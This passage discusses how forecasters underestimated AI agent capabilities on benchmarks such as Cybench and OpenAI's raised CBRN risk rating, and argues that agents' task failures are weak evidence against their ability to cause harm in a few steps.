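The forecasters in AI Digest's survey underestimated these abilities. Their largest benchmark error, in percentage points, was on Cybench, where agents scored 20 points higher than the forecasters expected. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did.

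An agent's failures at assigned work are therefore fair evidence that it can't yet carry out a long plan against resistance, but weak evidence that it can't do harm in a few steps, especially where it can retry and see at once whether it succeeded. Even the evidence about long plans goes out of date quickly as agents become able to finish longer tasks.
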